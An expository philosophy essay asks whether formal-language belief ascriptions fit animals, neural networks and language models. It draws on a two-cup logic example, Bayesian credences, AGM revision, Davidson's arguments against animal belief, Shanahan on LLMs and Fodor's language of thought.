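# Can beliefs written in a formal language be ascribed to systems that do not think in words?

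## What it means to write a belief in a formal language

A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, can be true or false, and guides what its holder does. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six will hurry at half past five, and is wrong if it shuts at seven. Philosophers and logicians usually study beliefs through sentences, and the more technical among them use sentences of a formal language. A formal language is a set of symbols with exact rules for building formulas and for determining when each formula is true. On this approach, an ordinary English sentence is a loose version of some formula.

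People can state much of what they believe, so writing their beliefs as formulas works fairly naturally, but it is harder for other candidates for belief. A rat may find its way through a maze with something like a mental map. Engineers have trained some neural networks only on the moves of a board game, some on video, and others on text and images together. These systems carry information about the world and act on it, and much of that information has never been in words. Philosophers of mind, logicians and AI researchers disagree about whether a formula can still state what such a system believes, and part of their disagreement is over what someone who writes down such a formula is claiming.

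According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a stance towards a proposition. The proposition is the content of the belief, the way it represents the world as being. An English speaker who says "snow is white" and a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in different sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who presumably expressed his belief that the earth moves in Italian, and who shares that belief with people who now express it in English. One person can also hope or fear what another believes. Belief differs from desire in that a belief that does not match the world is false, while a desire that the world does not match is only unsatisfied.

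Nobody has settled what a proposition is. Some theories treat it as a structure of concepts, and others as the set of possible situations in which the belief would be true. The two kinds of theory give different numbers of propositions, even for a very small language.

### A language with two atoms

Suppose an animal is in front of two upturned cups, either of which may hide food. Let L stand for "there is food under the left cup" and R for "there is food under the right cup". These are the atoms of the language, the formulas with no smaller formula inside them. The only other formulas are those built from the atoms by putting ¬ ("not") in front of a formula or by joining two formulas with ∧ ("and") or ∨ ("or", in the sense that allows both). For example, L ∨ R and ¬(L ∧ ¬R) are formulas.

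Under the truth rule, a situation makes each atom either true or false. Then ¬α is true exactly when α is false, α ∧ β is true exactly when both parts are true, and α ∨ β is true exactly when at least one part is true. With two atoms there are four situations: food under both cups, under the left only, under the right only, or under neither.

Suppose the animal watched someone hide food without seeing which cup it went under, and then saw the person lift the right cup and reveal nothing. In this language its beliefs are the set {L ∨ R, ¬R}. Only one of the four situations makes both formulas true, the one with food on the left only. The set is consistent because at least one situation makes all of it true. It also entails L, because L is true in every situation where the whole set is true. Adding ¬L makes the set inconsistent, because no situation makes all three formulas true. Someone who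 knew nothing about animals or cups could check these results from a list of the four situations.

The main reason to use a formal language is that each formula has exact truth conditions, so questions about consistency and inference have definite answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* traces this ambition to Leibniz, who hoped for a calculus that could settle scientific disputes. It also describes a more modest benefit, which is probably the real one. People who state their principles precisely find out that several attractive ones contradict each other. The same entry notes that once a framework is in place, some good questions become impossible to express in it. The two-cup language cannot distinguish a grape from a nut, or place the food nearer one edge of the cup than the other, though the animal may well be sensitive to both differences.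 These limits were set by whoever chose L and R as the atoms, not by the animal.

The two theories of propositions give different counts of the propositions the toy language can express. The language has infinitely many formulas, including L, ¬¬L, ¬¬¬¬L and L ∧ (R ∨ ¬R), but these four are true in exactly the same situations. If a proposition is a set of situations, all four express the same proposition, and the whole language expresses only sixteen, because four situations form only sixteen different sets. Logicians call such a collection an algebra of propositions, meaning that applying "not", "and" or "or" to its members always gives another member. If a proposition has a structure of concepts instead, ¬¬L may well differ from L, and someone slow at logic could believe one without the other. A theorist who wants to describe slow reasoners therefore has a reason to prefer the second theory.

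### Degrees of belief

Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayesianism, the usual theory, has three rules for credences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states for an algebra of propositions. First, no credence is negative. Second, the proposition that is true in every situation has credence 1. Third, when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences.

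With finitely many situations, this means dividing a total of 1 among them and adding up the relevant shares. Here is an example, with made-up numbers, of what the animal might believe before anyone lifts a cup.

| Food under | Formula | Credence at first | Credence after learning ¬R |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cups | L ∧ R | 0.1 | 0 |
| the left cup only | L ∧ ¬R | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| the right cup only | ¬L ∧ R | 0.3 | 0 |
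| neither cup | ¬L ∧ ¬R | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The animal's first credence in L is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and its credence in L ∨ R is 0.8. The last column shows conditionalization, the standard rule for learning. When the animal learns that the right cup is empty, the situations that conflict with this drop to zero. The remaining credences, 0.4 and 0.2, add up to 0.6, so the rule divides each by 0.6 to bring the total back to 1. In symbols, for new evidence E with a credence above zero,

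new credence in X = old credence in (X ∧ E) ÷ old credence in E.

The ratio between the remaining situations does not change, so "left only" is still twice as credible as "neither". If the animal then also learns L ∨ R, "neither" is ruled out and the credence in L rises to 1, the same conclusion reached by deduction alone above.

A well-known argument that credences should obey these rules uses bets. If an agent has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, a total of 1.05, and will pay up to the matching price for a bet, it will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 to get $100 back and loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Some philosophers are not persuaded, since a person can be very confident and still hate betting. Even the theory's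 supporters offer it as an account of how credences ought to behave, and psychologists have long shown that people's credences do not behave that way. Anyone who ascribes exact credences to an animal or a network is therefore idealising, as is anyone who ascribes them to a person.

A further problem is how credence relates to plain belief. A common answer is that to believe something is to have a high enough credence in it. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), a computational study of how people infer each other's mental states, uses this idea. It translates "the player knows that the red key is in box 1 or box 2" into a formula that is true when the player's probability that the key is in one of those boxes passes a threshold and the key really is in one of them.

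Using a credence threshold to define belief is convenient, but it allows an animal to believe two things without believing their conjunction, which theories of plain belief usually forbid. With a threshold of 0.75 and the first column of credences, the animal believes that there is food somewhere (0.8) and that the food is not under both cups (0.9). Together these mean that exactly one cup has food, which the animal does not believe because its credence in that is only 0.7. The literature contains several mutually incompatible ways to avoid this problem.

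### Belief sets and the perfect logician

The dominant theory of how plain beliefs should change is AGM, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents everything an agent believes as a set of sentences in a formal language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes this set as closed under logical consequence, meaning that it contains every sentence that follows from it. Three operations change the set. Expansion adds a sentence and everything that then follows. Contraction removes a sentence, and enough others that it no longer follows from what remains. Revision adds a sentence while keeping the set consistent, which in the standard construction means first removing the sentence's negation by contraction and then adding the sentence by expansion.

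In the cup example, the animal believes L ∨ R and ¬R, and so, by closure, L. It then learns that the right cup did have food, stuck to the inside, so it must revise by R. It had concluded L only because the right cup looked empty, so presumably it should now be undecided about the left cup. AGM's basic rules allow that result, but they also allow the animal to keep L or switch to ¬L. A closed set contains L alongside everything else, with no record that L was a conclusion drawn from ¬R, so the choice must depend on something outside the set, such as a ranking of which beliefs are more worth keeping. Partly for this reason, rival theories start from a smaller, unclosed base of beliefs.

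A more famous consequence of closure is logical omniscience, which means that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Credences require the same assumption, because a logical truth holds in every situation and so must have credence 1, however long and complicated its formula. No person meets this standard. Einstein, for example, raised his credence in general relativity after working out that it implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. He had derived a consequence of the theory but made no new observation, so on the usual interpretation of conditionalization, his credence should not have changed.

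Logicians keep the assumption because it makes the mathematics manageable, and some also defend it as an interpretation of the belief set. Isaac Levi proposed that the set contains what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than the agent actually believes. On his reading, a person who misses a consequence of their beliefs has failed to live up to a commitment.

That makes the omniscient agent useful as a standard of comparison. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, studied what happens when engineers change a single fact stored in a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. They wrote a small formal language with sentences of the form "subject, relation, object" plus "and", "or" and "not", trained a model from scratch on a corpus in that language, and computed what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from the same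 corpus. Then they altered facts one at a time. Changing where a person in this invented world studied, for instance, may also change the person's most likely occupation. When an edit should have changed a related answer like this, the edited model got it right 1% of the time. The model was tiny, and the researchers expect that larger ones might do better. If the corpus had been in ordinary English, nobody could have said exactly what the right answers were.

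### The noisy mapping

People report their beliefs in languages such as English or Italian, not in the two-cup language. The noisy mapping is the imperfect match between ordinary sentences and formulas, in which one sentence may fit several formulas and one formula may fit several sentences.

The noise in natural language has several sources. Some sentences are ambiguous. For example, "Blake's uncle" could be a brother of Blake's mother or father. Some are vague, with no sharp line between the cases where they are true and those where they are false. Many depend on who is talking and what everyone present already takes for granted. Speakers can also express the same content in endless ways. These problems are practical as well as philosophical. Hase and colleagues found that researchers had been testing language models on items such as "Los Angeles is known for its food", which one dataset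 labels false. A sensible respondent would dispute another item, which expects the single answer "actor" for Tom Hanks's profession, although a web search lists thirteen.

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) propose that the meaning of a sentence is a context-sensitive mapping from that sentence to a probability distribution over expressions in a formal language. The formal language is a probabilistic programming language, whose expressions are small programs describing how a situation might have come about and with what probability. Understanding a sentence then takes two steps. A translator turns the sentence into an expression, given the conversation so far, and an inference engine works out what is probable given that expression and everything before it.

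Their opening example is a tug-of-war tournament. The program gives each player a hidden strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a level of laziness between 0 and 1. They used Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on computer code, as the translator, after showing it a handful of sample translations. Codex turned "pretty strong" into strength > 60, "real slackers" into laziness > 0.9, and "several of the faculty" into a count of at least three. It translated match reports into the same function, won-against, even when they contained neither "won" nor "against". The inference engine then simulated a thousand tournaments consistent with the reports so far and estimated a newcomer's chance of beating the reigning strong man at 23.9%.

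This translation handles different wordings of the same content rather well, and it gives vague words a sharp value when a calculation needs one. The translator chooses that value, however, and Wong and colleagues concede, about a similar phrase, that the choice of threshold is arbitrary and no answer is the correct one. The translation also loses some meaning. For example, "even working as a team" suggests that two players cooperated well, but the program doesn't record this. Their examples are demonstrations on small invented worlds, so they are better evidence that such a mapping is possible and useful than that human understanding works this way.

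The proposal affects every attempt to infer a system's beliefs from the sentences it agrees with. Hase and colleagues criticise another test item, "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which a dataset labels true. The sentence leaves open whether someone with $20 or $100 left at the end of the month counts, and whether holidays are an expense. The economist Gary Burtless cautioned, as PolitiFact reported, that "living paycheck to paycheck" has no precise definition. Organisations that measure it have to choose a definition, and their choices differ. The Bank of America Institute (2025) counted households that spend more than 95% of their income on necessities, and found nearly 24%. Survey data from PYMNTS Intelligence put two-thirds of US consumers in the category in January 2026, including 42.7% who had no trouble paying their bills. If "half" means at least half, the sentence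 is false on the bank's definition and true on the survey's, even if the two organisations agree about every household's finances.

Now imagine a system that has seen neither figure. It has a credence of 0.3 in reading A, that at least half of households spend over 95% of their income on necessities. It has a credence of 0.7 in reading B, that at least half of adults would describe themselves as having nothing to spare between one payday and the next. In the present conversation it gives A a weight of 0.6 as an interpretation of the sentence, and B a weight of 0.4. These numbers are only illustrative. If someone asks the system how far it agrees with the English sentence, a natural score is the average over the readings:

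0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46.

The system thinks reading A is rather unlikely and reading B rather likely. The score of 0.46 matches neither credence and makes the system look undecided. We also can't recover the two credences from the score, because a system with credence 0.46 in both readings would produce the same score.

Context can change the score even when the system's beliefs about money stay the same. Among economists, the weight on A might rise to 0.9, which lowers the score to 0.34. Around a kitchen table, the weight might fall to 0.2, which raises the score to 0.62. An observer who saw only the scores would think the system had changed its mind. Something similar can happen with negation. If the weights don't change, the negated sentence scores 0.54 and the two scores add up to 1, as they should. But suppose the system takes the wording "it is not the case that half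 of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as more informal, and the weights shift to 0.3 and 0.7. Then the negated sentence scores 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, the two scores add up to 0.88, and a system with perfectly coherent credences looks incoherent.

If the weights are the system's own probabilities for what the speaker meant, and the speaker's meaning has no bearing on the economic facts, then 0.46 is the system's credence that whatever the speaker meant is true. That proposition is partly about the speaker, so it is the wrong one to write down for somebody who wants to know what the system thinks about household budgets.

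*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that language models' credences attach to phrasings instead of propositions, and says that coherent credences under paraphrase and translation would refute this. Only measurement can show how much the answers of actual models shift with wording. The arithmetic above shows only that some shifting is compatible with well-ordered underlying credences, so a test must hold the interpretation fixed before counting a shift against the system.

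### What the formula claims about the system

Suppose an observer writes L ∧ R for an animal that believes there is food under both the left cup and the right cup. On the structure reading, the observer is claiming that the belief is built like the formula. One part of the animal's inner state would stand for food on the left, another would stand for food on the right, and something would join them. The left part would recur whenever the animal believed L by itself. On the more cautious description reading, the observer is claiming only that the formula correctly describes what the animal believes, whatever the belief consists of.

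A formula can describe what a state represents without describing how the state works. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief describes an imaginary organism that enters a state called alpha when P is true and a state called beta when P and Q are both true. Alpha and beta have nothing in common apart from what they indicate. "P ∧ Q" fairly describes what beta represents, but it is wrong as an account of how beta works, because no part of beta is about P. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that human thought, by contrast, takes place in an inner language whose parts can be recombined. Wong and colleagues lean toward the same view when they call their programming language a language of thought, and they add that infants and animals think without having any natural language. They treat the formulas as part of thinking itself and English as a way to communicate them.

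Much formal work needs only the description reading, in which a formula specifies what an agent believes but not how the agent stores it. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) treats an agent's mental representation of a scene as, conceptually, one very long formula, the conjunction of every basic fact about where the keys and boxes are. The formula would still be a convenient way to specify the content if the agent stored the scene as a picture. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) writes an AI system's beliefs as a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, and allows that the system may represent the world only implicitly. Similarly, we can describe an animal's confidence as 0.4 without implying that there is a numeral in its head, just as we can describe the air as 20°C without implying that the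 air contains one.

The description reading is easier to satisfy, and a critic can fairly ask whether it is too easy, since an ingenious observer can fit formulas to a thermostat. Its defenders must explain what makes one description correct and another merely possible. Defenders of the structure reading must either look inside the system or argue that only recombining parts could explain what it does, because an animal's choices between cups may fit a formula very well without revealing its inner workings.

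Neither reading requires the system to be able to say what it believes. Philosophers who identify belief with a pattern of dispositions often include agreeing when someone utters the relevant sentence, but they also include being surprised when the belief proves false and relying on its truth when making plans. A Muscovite in 1937 could believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and never say so because it was dangerous. The animal that has seen the empty right cup reaches for the left one, and may search around if it finds nothing there. Requiring speech as well would exclude the animal from the start, and that requirement needs its own argument. It would also mean identifying every belief through the noisy mapping, where a firm 0.3 and a firm 0.7 can come out as 0.46.

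## The view that only language users have beliefs

The best-known argument that only language users have beliefs comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). He holds that a creature cannot have beliefs, or any other propositional attitudes, unless it can interpret what someone else says. On this view, a creature with no language has no beliefs. Davidson still allows that people have thoughts they can't find words for, and he doesn't reduce thinking to silent talking.

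Davidson argues mainly against an example from Norman Malcolm, another American philosopher. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs at an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't notice the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost surely be right. Davidson gives three arguments against this, but only one would show, if it worked, that the dog has no beliefs at all.

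### One belief needs many others

Davidson's argument from the network of beliefs goes roughly like this:

1. A belief is the belief it is because of its place among many other beliefs, most of them true.
2. So nobody can reasonably ascribe one belief to a creature without reason to ascribe many others.
3. If the creature doesn't speak, we soon come to beliefs that we have no idea how to check for.

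Davidson argues that even wondering whether a gun is loaded requires believing that a gun is a weapon, that it is a fairly durable physical object, and so on without a definite end. The dog would likewise need general beliefs about trees to believe that a cat went up an oak, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Davidson does not require any particular one of these beliefs, but if the dog had none of them, he sees no reason to call its belief a belief about a tree.

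The first premise is plausible, and one can accept it but still reject Davidson's conclusion. The third premise is weaker. Davidson's examples of supporting beliefs include that cats can climb trees and that the cat seen running a moment ago is still in the neighbourhood. The dog's behaviour is evidence about both, since it looks up instead of digging and stays instead of wandering off. The dog probably has no view on whether trees need water, which is a reason to doubt that it has our concept of a tree, but it may have a different concept, of tall things that cats can climb and dogs can't.

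Davidson also applies this reasoning to people, which creates a problem for his view. He asks whether the ancients who supposedly believed the earth was flat were thinking about this earth at all, given that they didn't know it was one of several cold, solid bodies circling a hot star. He thinks this question weakens our confidence that they had that belief. But the ancients had language, so if an odd or sparse network of beliefs makes a particular belief hard to identify, having language doesn't remove the difficulty.

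Someone might still ask whether the dog has concepts or only trained reactions. Elisabeth Camp's *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009) gives a criterion for having concepts that does not require speech. A thinker must be able to recombine its representational abilities into many different thoughts, and to entertain those thoughts when it isn't directly confronted with what they are about. A frog that snaps at any small dark thing crossing its view fails, because its representation of a fly only ever triggers the snap. An animal that works out how to reach food it can't currently see does better, since it must represent the absent food and connect it with something it could do.

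Malcolm's dog provides part of the evidence needed, because it acts on where it takes the cat to be even though the cat is out of sight. But one episode isn't enough to show recombination. We would also need to know whether the same dog looks behind the shed when the cat runs there, and looks up the oak for a ball that has lodged in it. Speech would be only one way of answering these questions. Davidson himself concluded that these considerations suggest only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language.

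### The oak or the oldest tree in sight

Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat went up last time. Davidson asks which of these the dog believes the cat went up. The question has an answer for a person, because replacing one description of a thing with another can make a true report of someone's attitudes false. Someone can intend to bite the apple in his hand without intending to bite the only apple with a worm in it, even if they are the same apple. Philosophers call this opacity, and Davidson treats it as the distinguishing feature of propositional attitudes. He can't see how anything a dog does would settle which description belongs in the report of its belief, so he doubts that the dog has such attitudes.

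An obvious reply is to drop the description and say only that the dog thinks, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson answers that this still implies the dog picks out the tree somehow, and he asks what description would suit a dog.

But a dog's behaviour can settle more than he allows. If we repeated the chase in a garden where the oak was the youngest tree, the dog would presumably still bark up the oak, so the tree's age is irrelevant. If it ran to last week's tree even when the cat had plainly headed for another, we would have some reason to write "the same tree as last time". The original scene already rules out the belief that the cat went up the maple. These tests can't settle whether to write "oak", "tree" or "tall thing that cats go up". The dog may pick out the tree by its look, smell and position, with no English phrase matching that combination exactly. This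 mismatch is another instance of the noisy mapping, and it is due to English as much as to the dog.

Opacity doesn't seem to depend on words either. A dog might growl at its owner when he wears a carnival mask and wag its tail when he takes it off. The dog would be treating the same person differently depending on how he appeared to it. An observer who reported that the dog took its owner for an intruder would have to say under which appearance, much as we do when we report the beliefs of people who don't know that Clark Kent is Superman.

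Davidson raises a related difficulty about interpreting choices. Frank Ramsey had shown how an orderly enough pattern of choices between gambles reveals both how strongly someone believes things and how much they want things. Davidson replies that a man who takes an apple instead of a pear may prefer what is on his left, what is red, or what he saw first. Repeated trials make some of these explanations more plausible than others, but we can't tell from the trials when he counts two options as the same.

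Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory Davidson drew on in later work, argued in his essay *Animal Interpretation* (1985) that animals can have beliefs. In Jeffrey's theory, credences and preferences attach to propositions, not to sentences, so the mathematics doesn't require the chooser to have words. An observer could use an algebra of propositions only as fine as the animal's own distinctions. If a proposition is a set of situations, and the dog never distinguishes situations by the age of the trees in them, then its algebra contains no separate proposition about the oldest tree. The algebra therefore can't express whether the dog believes such a proposition, just as the two-cup language can't express whether the food is a grape or a nut.

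José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), determines the content of a wordless belief by asking what would have to be true for the actions based on it to succeed. The dog's efforts at the oak can bring it closer to the cat only if the cat is up the tree, regardless of the tree's age. On this account, the dog has a belief definite enough to be false, and Malcolm's example requires no more than that.

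Davidson admitted in *Thought and Talk* that his point about fine distinctions was not an argument against wordless thought. At best, it showed that without speech the evidence won't justify the distinctions we usually make. Crispin Wright (1978), reviewing the volume in which the essay appeared, thought Davidson should have gone further. In Wright's example, Fido's master is also the president of the bank. If we can do nothing to justify saying that Fido believes his master is home rather than that the president of the bank is home, Wright thinks it seriously questionable whether Fido's behaviour gives the ascription any sense.

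Wright's challenge has force only if the behaviour is compatible with every description, and it isn't. It may fit both "master" and "bank president" while ruling out "the postman". We don't normally treat a description as senseless just because a more precise one is unavailable.

Davidson held that some indeterminacy remains in all interpretation, including interpretation of speech. Couto (2022), in *Can There Be Thought Without Words?*, recognizes that this threatens the view that only language users have beliefs, because if indeterminacy were enough reason to doubt that dogs have beliefs, we would also have to doubt that other people do. Couto once hoped to answer this by saying that speakers' beliefs are less indeterminate, but gave that up because they are still somewhat indeterminate. It seems simpler to conclude that indeterminacy doesn't rule out belief in either case.

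Davidson's argument is stronger for certain kinds of content. He asks how, without speech, we could distinguish a general belief from a string of particular ones, or ascribe a hope that everyone is loved by someone. Murphy's lecture notes *Donald Davidson* cite a similar remark of Wittgenstein's, that a dog can expect its master to beat it but can't expect him to beat it tomorrow. So there may be many beliefs that nobody could have grounds to ascribe to a dog, but it doesn't follow that the belief about the cat is one of them.

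### Knowing that one could be wrong

Davidson accepts that we explain and sometimes predict what dogs and even frogs do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and that we have no practical alternative. He denies that this settles whether they have any. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning left. That person might be justified, and would still be wrong. Davidson knows better because he knows that people with the relevant desire and beliefs designed the missile. (The comparison is less helpful for dogs, as he half admits, because nobody has the better explanation.) He therefore needs to say what language supplies that belief requires, and his answer is the concept of error:

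1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief, which includes the idea that what it believes may be false.
2. Only a creature that communicates in language can have that concept.
3. So only such creatures have beliefs.

If both premises are true, the dog has no beliefs, however cleverly we test it.

Davidson supports the first premise with an argument about surprise. In his example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, he says, he must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, not merely swap one belief for the other, and noticing the contrast requires a belief about a belief. He argues that having any beliefs requires having many, and that anyone with that many must be open to such surprises, so anyone with beliefs has the concept of belief.

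The weak step in Davidson's argument is from being wrong to knowing that one can be wrong. The dog at the oak is wrong, and if it gives up and tries the maple, it has corrected itself, in the sense that the world has changed what the dog is prepared to act on. Davidson would call such a dog startled at most. But he has only described reflective human surprise, and hasn't shown that a creature without such reflection lacks the original belief.

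Other accounts of belief explain how a system can be in error without having the concept of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fred Dretske's view, which starts from internal systems whose function is to track some feature of the world. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down and away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. If one is moved to the southern hemisphere, its magnets guide it up instead. It then misrepresents where safety lies, though nobody would credit it with the concept of a mistake. Dretske doesn't credit it with beliefs either. On his view, beliefs require an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour, which a dog could well have.

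Malcolm and Bermúdez agree with Davidson that reflecting on one's own thoughts requires language, but not that having beliefs does. Malcolm held that a dog can believe the cat went up the oak, but that only a language user can be aware of being aware of it. Bermúdez argues that thinking about a thought requires a sentence to hold it in place while it is examined. On his view, animals without language have beliefs about the world but none about beliefs. This is close to accepting Davidson's second premise without the first.

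Adina Roskies suspects that the two premises use "concept of belief" in different senses. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies goes through the possible readings and finds that on each consistent one, a premise is false. All the premises are true only if the phrase changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. Roughly, the more a theorist includes in the concept, the more plausible it is that only speakers have it, and the less plausible it is that every believer must have it.

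Davidson supports the second premise with an analogy. A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of an object but not its distance. Finding the distance requires a second position. Davidson thinks that the idea of an objective world similarly requires a second creature, which responds to the same object and is connected to the first by language. He calls this triangulation. He admits that he doesn't know how to show that language is the only way to arrive at the contrast between belief and truth, and says only that he has no idea how else one could arrive at it.

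Murphy's notes illustrate triangulation with two monkeys that scream and climb when they see a lion. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees this wrong response, and the pair might develop a way of responding to such mistakes. But the monkeys don't talk, so if the idea of a mistake could begin there, it requires another creature to interact with, not language. Davidson would reply that a reaction to a reaction is still only a disposition. He compares toilet training a dog or a child to repairing a bath so that it won't overflow, since neither teaches the concept of doing something wrong. He may be right, but he would still need to explain what speech adds.

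Davidson held that a creature that had always lived alone could have no thoughts. In *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, Montminy argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be *able* to triangulate, not that it must already have done so.

Couto reads Davidson more charitably, as claiming only that we could never confirm that wordless animals think, without meaning to deny that they do. Some passages support this reading. In 1987, for example, Davidson wrote about monkeys' alarm cries and said he was not arguing that monkeys lack intentions or beliefs. But in *Rational Animals* he states flatly that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language. This stronger claim is harder to defend than the one Couto attributes to him. Of the three arguments, only the argument from error could support the stronger claim, but one of its premises looks false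 and Davidson says he can't prove another.

### Talking machines and silent robots

In *Rational Animals* Davidson declined to say whether computers could be rational. If we apply his requirements anyway, a language model trained only on text looks better placed than a robot that acts well in silence. Someone can ask the model whether the oak is the oldest tree in sight. It will supply any number of sentences about leaves, soil and firewood, and it can discuss its own mistakes. The robot may find its way round a building and search again when a cup turns out to be empty, yet Davidson could treat it like the missile and explain what it does by what its designers believed and wanted. (This works best for a robot whose designers wrote its routines by hand. If it learned from experience, there may be no designer who ever believed what it seems to believe about the cup.)

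That would be a strange result, and Davidson's later work avoids it. In a 1990 essay, he discussed Alan Turing's proposal that a computer thinks if a questioner can't tell its typed answers from a person's. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he held that typed answers can show that a machine puts its sentences together correctly, but not that it means anything by them. To show that it does, an interpreter must see what in a shared world causes the answers, and the machine must have a history of dealing with other speakers and with objects. A model that has only ever dealt with text would fail this requirement, and the silent robot would fail because it doesn't speak. If Montminy is right that the capacity is enough, a model newly connected to a camera and a human partner might not need to build up a history first.

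Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, also cares about a shared world, but he starts from how the word "belief" is used rather than from a condition on having thoughts. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says that the word originally applies to living, active humans and other animals, whose behaviour changes when they find something out. His example is a pot across the room that may or may not have water in it. A person can go over, look in and report back, but a simple chatbot can't, so he thinks that speaking loosely of its beliefs, though natural, is misleading without qualification.

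Shanahan ranks systems by how far they are from the human case, where the word "belief" is ordinarily used. The bare language model ranks lowest, since it only assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Chatbots come next, followed by models that also take in images, models that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally models that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world. Using the word requires less caution at each step. He denies that this is a theory of what belief is, so he has shown only that the word fits the lower systems less well, not that they have no beliefs.

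Every system in Shanahan's ranking contains a language model, so he does not say whether a robot without one could have beliefs, but his reasons favour ascribing them. Suppose such a robot crosses the room, finds the pot empty and fills it without speaking. Except that the robot gives no report, this is very close to the situation in which he thinks we learned to talk about belief. For Davidson, the robot's lack of language would be enough to rule out beliefs.

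## The view that thought without words still has the structure of sentences

Davidson held that only speakers have beliefs. Jerry Fodor also tied belief to sentences, but he meant sentences inside the head, in a code that need not match any language people speak. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he proposed that an animal believes there is food under the left cup when it has an inner formula with that meaning, draws conclusions from it and acts as if it were true. An animal that only wants food to be there has the same formula but uses it differently.

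An inner formula would be a physical pattern, perhaps of activity in nerve cells. A dog could have such patterns without knowing any words, so on Fodor's view a wordless creature can satisfy even the structure reading.

To be a formula, a pattern must have parts, and its content must depend on the content of those parts. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives the example of "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves". The word "carpet" contains "pet", but its meaning doesn't depend on the meaning of "pet".

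The parts must also affect reasoning. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended this claim in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple linked units. Today's neural networks descend from that programme. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider the step from "A and B" to "A". A machine that works on formulas needs one rule, which takes any formula of the form P ∧ Q and writes down P. The rule works even for conjunctions the machine has never processed. A simple network might have one unit labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and go from the first to the second because training strengthened the link between them. It would need a different link to get from "C and D" to "C".

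### The dog chases the cat

Fodor and Pylyshyn have two arguments that thought must have parts. The first, from productivity, is that there seems to be no longest thought, and a finite brain can represent indefinitely many propositions only if it builds its representations from a limited stock of parts, using rules it can reapply. Nobody ever thinks infinitely many thoughts, so the premise is an idealisation, and the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland rejected it. They pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also puts one clause inside another, so the difficulty probably comes from limited memory. They left the matter open because their other argument needs a weaker premise. A weaker premise is also useful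 for wordless animals, since it's hard to imagine an experiment showing that a dog's thoughts can be of any length.

The second argument is from systematicity, the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think related ones. Somebody who can think that the dog chases the cat can also think that the cat chases the dog. (Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example is John loving the girl.) Abilities learned from a phrase book wouldn't come in pairs like this. A tourist could memorise the English for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps, and people don't seem to have them in thought either. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions:

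Chases(dog, cat)

Chases(cat, dog)

Other ways of representing the scene do worse. A bare list of active concepts, {dog, cat, chases}, is the same for both thoughts. A list that includes roles, {dog-as-chaser, cat-as-chased}, distinguishes them, but if "dog-as-chaser" is a single feature without parts, it is no more closely related to "dog-as-chased" than to "has a handle". A mind that worked this way could easily have one of the thoughts and lack the other, and the theory doesn't explain why this never happens.

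Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the argument covers animals too. If it didn't, they wrote, many animals should be able to learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They called this an empirical question and said they were prepared to bet on the answer. They allowed for exceptions, such as an animal that responds to the outline of a predator as a single unanalysed shape.

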